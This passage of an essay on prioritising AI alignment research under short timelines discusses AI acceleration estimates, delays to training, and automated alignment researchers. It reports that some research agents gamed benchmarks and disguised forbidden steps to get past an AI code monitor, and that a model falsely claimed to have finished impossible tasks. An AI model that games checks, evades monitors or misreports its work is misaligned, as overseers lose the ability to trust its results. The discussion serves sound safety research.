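A mistaken rejection does the most damage when the deadline leaves just enough time to carry out the agenda and little time to reconsider the rejection. Worley assumes that missing a good method only causes delay, which is roughly right in the bottom row but badly wrong for a deadline of six years.

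Nobody knows the deadline, so a funder has to weigh the possibilities. At a baseline chance (q) of 50%, the hypothetical agenda from the earlier examples was worth 0.5 percentage points before subtracting 0.1 points for effort. Suppose it needs five years, and the deadline is either three or ten years away. The agenda is worth pursuing if the chance of the longer deadline is above 20%, so a funder who thinks three years is much more likely can still reasonably support it.

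The threshold rises if the same people could do faster work instead. If they could finish a project worth 0.3 points in two years, in time for either deadline, the slow agenda would need more than a 60% chance of the longer deadline to be the better choice. A short deadline therefore counts against slow agendas mainly when there is good fast work to do instead.

### How much time there may be

The most detailed recent evidence on the pace of AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had a small team spend eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear goal. METR tentatively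 attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main calculation gives a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

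METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Suppose dangerous AI was ten years away at the old pace. At 1.3 times that pace, it is 7.7 years away, and a five-year agenda finishes with 2.7 years to spare. At twice the pace, the agenda finishes just as the deadline arrives. At three times the pace, the deadline arrives after 3.3 years, before the agenda is finished.

These figures also assume that the pace will stay constant. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the development of even better AI, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But a lack of visible obstacles is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and most of the measurements concern tasks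 with clear answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work.

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will be able to take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects this sooner than the writer Zvi Mowshowitz does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. Christiano, as described earlier, sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. Many others are sceptical of all these dates.

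Recent track records favour people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, including Todd, had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Eighteen months is a short test, and people who were right about this period may be wrong about the next, but this record makes it hard to justify dismissing short deadlines.

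Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a fast scenario allows or if it has no fallback when things take longer. Few agendas can avoid both problems on their own, but a field can by supporting some work that will be useful within months and some that will take years. Choosing every agenda for the same date makes less sense the more people disagree about the deadline.

### What six weeks of delay buys

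A company can also try to postpone the deadline. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

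In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay holds up one training run while the rest of the company's research continues.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both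 sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so any error in it would affect both.

None of these measures would let a five-year agenda finish before a three-year deadline, since even 126 days is only 7% of five years. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary, and that gaining them would probably require an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter.

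However, the two-to-three-day figure leaves out what people do during the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment. If a hundred people worked on alignment for six weeks, they would do more than eleven person-years of research. That could be worth more than the delay, depending on how much of the work is about alignment and how quickly newcomers become useful.

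### Automated researchers at four dollars an hour

If AI can do alignment research, a few weeks might be enough for work that used to take years. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems with language models, such as lying under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken belief and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a way to train the fault out of a small open model:

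1. Agents survey the published research on the problem.
2. Five agents then work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

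The agents repeat the last four steps for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 27%. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

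For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. These methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every comparison they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

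An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost $960, and one search produced roughly 150 scored methods, or about $6 each, excluding the processors used for training. A single human idea could cost $1,200. Weitzman's example favoured the safe option when the deadline allowed only one slow trial, but the same deadline can allow hundreds of trials this short.

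Chen and colleagues also tried having one model align a stronger one, which is closer to what companies might do in practice. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten chosen problems.

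### What the comparison leaves out

The agents had an advantage over the human researchers because they saw their scores and tried again about 150 times, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. A researcher who learned that a method had made the model worse at mathematics would normally adjust it and run it again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

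The optimiser's curse also inflates the best of 150 scores. If the methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. The unseen benchmark and the simulated conversations guard against this and are better evidence than the winning scores.

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the study's 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, after another model had searched the agents' records for it. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its search, and none became a reported result. That is reassuring about these agents, which were not trying very hard to hide their cheating. But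 the 2.4% includes only detected cases, and agents that tried harder to hide their cheating would be harder to catch.

A more basic limit is that the agents worked only on failures that people already know how to measure. They had a score to improve and got a new one within the hour. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a superintelligence would keep its goals in a new situation, or for whether an argument about debate is sound. The study also did not test whether the improvements last when developers then train a model extensively for other tasks.

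The variety of ideas did not correlate with results, though Philip Kitcher's argument for spreading researchers across approaches might suggest that the most varied searches would do best. Variety stayed flat or fell slightly while scores rose. For the problem of giving in to users, 98% of the methods were variations on one technique. Sharing results seemed to help. In a single trial, agents that could see each other's findings closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for those that couldn't.

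This is weak evidence against variety among agendas. Kitcher's argument concerns approaches that may not work at all, while the agents were refining techniques that already had a record of working. They also learned within an hour whether an idea was any good, so unlike the scientists in Zollman's model, they ran little risk of abandoning the better method after a few unlucky results. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods for two of the problems, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations on one problem and worse on the other.

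Left to themselves, the agents mostly built on published techniques. Chen and colleagues found that 95% of the agents' methods for stopping a model from seeking power trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, a standard approach. To defend against jailbreaks, the agents combined further safety training with a known way of editing the internal pattern behind a model's refusals. The experiment therefore shows that automation has made it much easier to refine known ideas, but it provides much less evidence about how hard it is to find new ones.

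### Which agendas automation speeds up

Faster research helps alignment only if it keeps up with the shrinking deadline. Suppose a deadline is six years away and AI doubles the pace of progress towards it, leaving three. An agenda that needed five years must then go about 1.7 times as fast to finish in time. An agenda with quick, clear measurements might easily speed up that much, but one that depends on long experiments or difficult judgements might miss a deadline it would have met without automation.

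Chen and colleagues see this danger in their own field. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. Alignment research could keep improving and still fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

Automation also gives people a reason to postpone an agenda without rejecting it. If a project would take people five years starting now, but AI will be able to do it in one year starting two years from now, waiting gets the result two years sooner. This supports Daniel Paleka's advice to delay engineering-heavy projects. The argument is weak for conceptual work, because nobody knows when AI will do that well or how people would recognise that it had. Someone also has to prepare the measurements that automated researchers need.

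### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that handing alignment research to AI could end in disaster even if the AI is not trying to sabotage anything. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI to study how to align the next. Before deploying a new system, the company needs an overall estimate of how likely the system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. The danger is that this estimate looks convincing but is badly wrong.

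To produce that estimate, somebody has to do tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly. One is deciding what a test result implies about behaviour outside the test. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Human researchers also make mistakes at these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find an AI's mistakes harder to spot:

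- Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people overlook.
- AI makes strange mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which could alert the model taking the test.
- Copies of one model share the same weights and training, so their errors are more likely to coincide than those of separate people.
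- AI can produce so much research that people can't trace how all of it fits together.
- Some solutions may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

Errors shared between papers cause the same problem here as critics who copy each other. Suppose ten favourable papers each double the odds that a new system is safe. Someone who started at even odds should be 99.9% sure if the papers are independent, but only 67% sure if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and so amount to one paper. Treating such papers as independent would make the overall estimate far too confident, even if each paper were correct on its own terms.

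In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes before they do much harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, people could discover the error only after deploying the system. Training the agents on human approval would not help where human judgement is at fault. Instead, the researchers consider training on easier tasks and hoping that the skill carries over, or using scalable oversight methods such as debate. They doubt that existing versions of debate can handle evidence with shared flaws.

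The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it applies. Bowkis and colleagues cite cases of bad behaviour in current models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting that it had finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of trials. Because people caught these cases, they are evidence that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers miss it. A direct test would be to hide errors in research papers and count how many of them reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments of this kind.

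The argument also doesn't apply equally to all research. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because benchmarks can show whether a method works, without relying on a person's impression. When AI writes proofs about software, a proof checker gives even stronger protection. But somebody still has to judge what a good benchmark score or a valid proof implies about the safety of a real system, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgement.

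### Cheaper to explore, riskier to rely on

Automation has made some agendas much easier to explore, but it may also have made the results riskier to rely on. Suppose one method in ten works, and reviewers never reject a good one. People try 100 methods, and reviewers catch 95% of the broken ones. Agents then try 1,000, and reviewers catch only 80% because there are more methods to check and the mistakes are unfamiliar. The share of accepted methods that are broken rises from about 31% to 64%.

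| | Methods tried | Working methods accepted | Broken methods accepted | Share of accepted methods that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human research | 100 | 10 | 4.5 | 69% |
| Automated research | 1,000 | 100 | 180 | 36% |

The agents find ten times as many working methods, but each accepted method is only about half as likely to work. At a baseline chance of 50%, a company would be right to rely on a typical method from the first row but not on one from the second. The catch rates are invented. If reviewers did as well with automated research as with human research, the share of accepted methods that work would stay at 69%.

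This weakens the case for refusing to explore a doubtful agenda, at least where agents can test its ideas in hours, but strengthens the case for a strict standard before anyone deploys a system based on the results. It also changes where money does the most good. A further check that caught three-quarters of the 180 broken methods would bring the share of working methods back to 69%, and there would be 100 of them to choose from instead of ten. Funders could spend what they save on the search on finding such a check.
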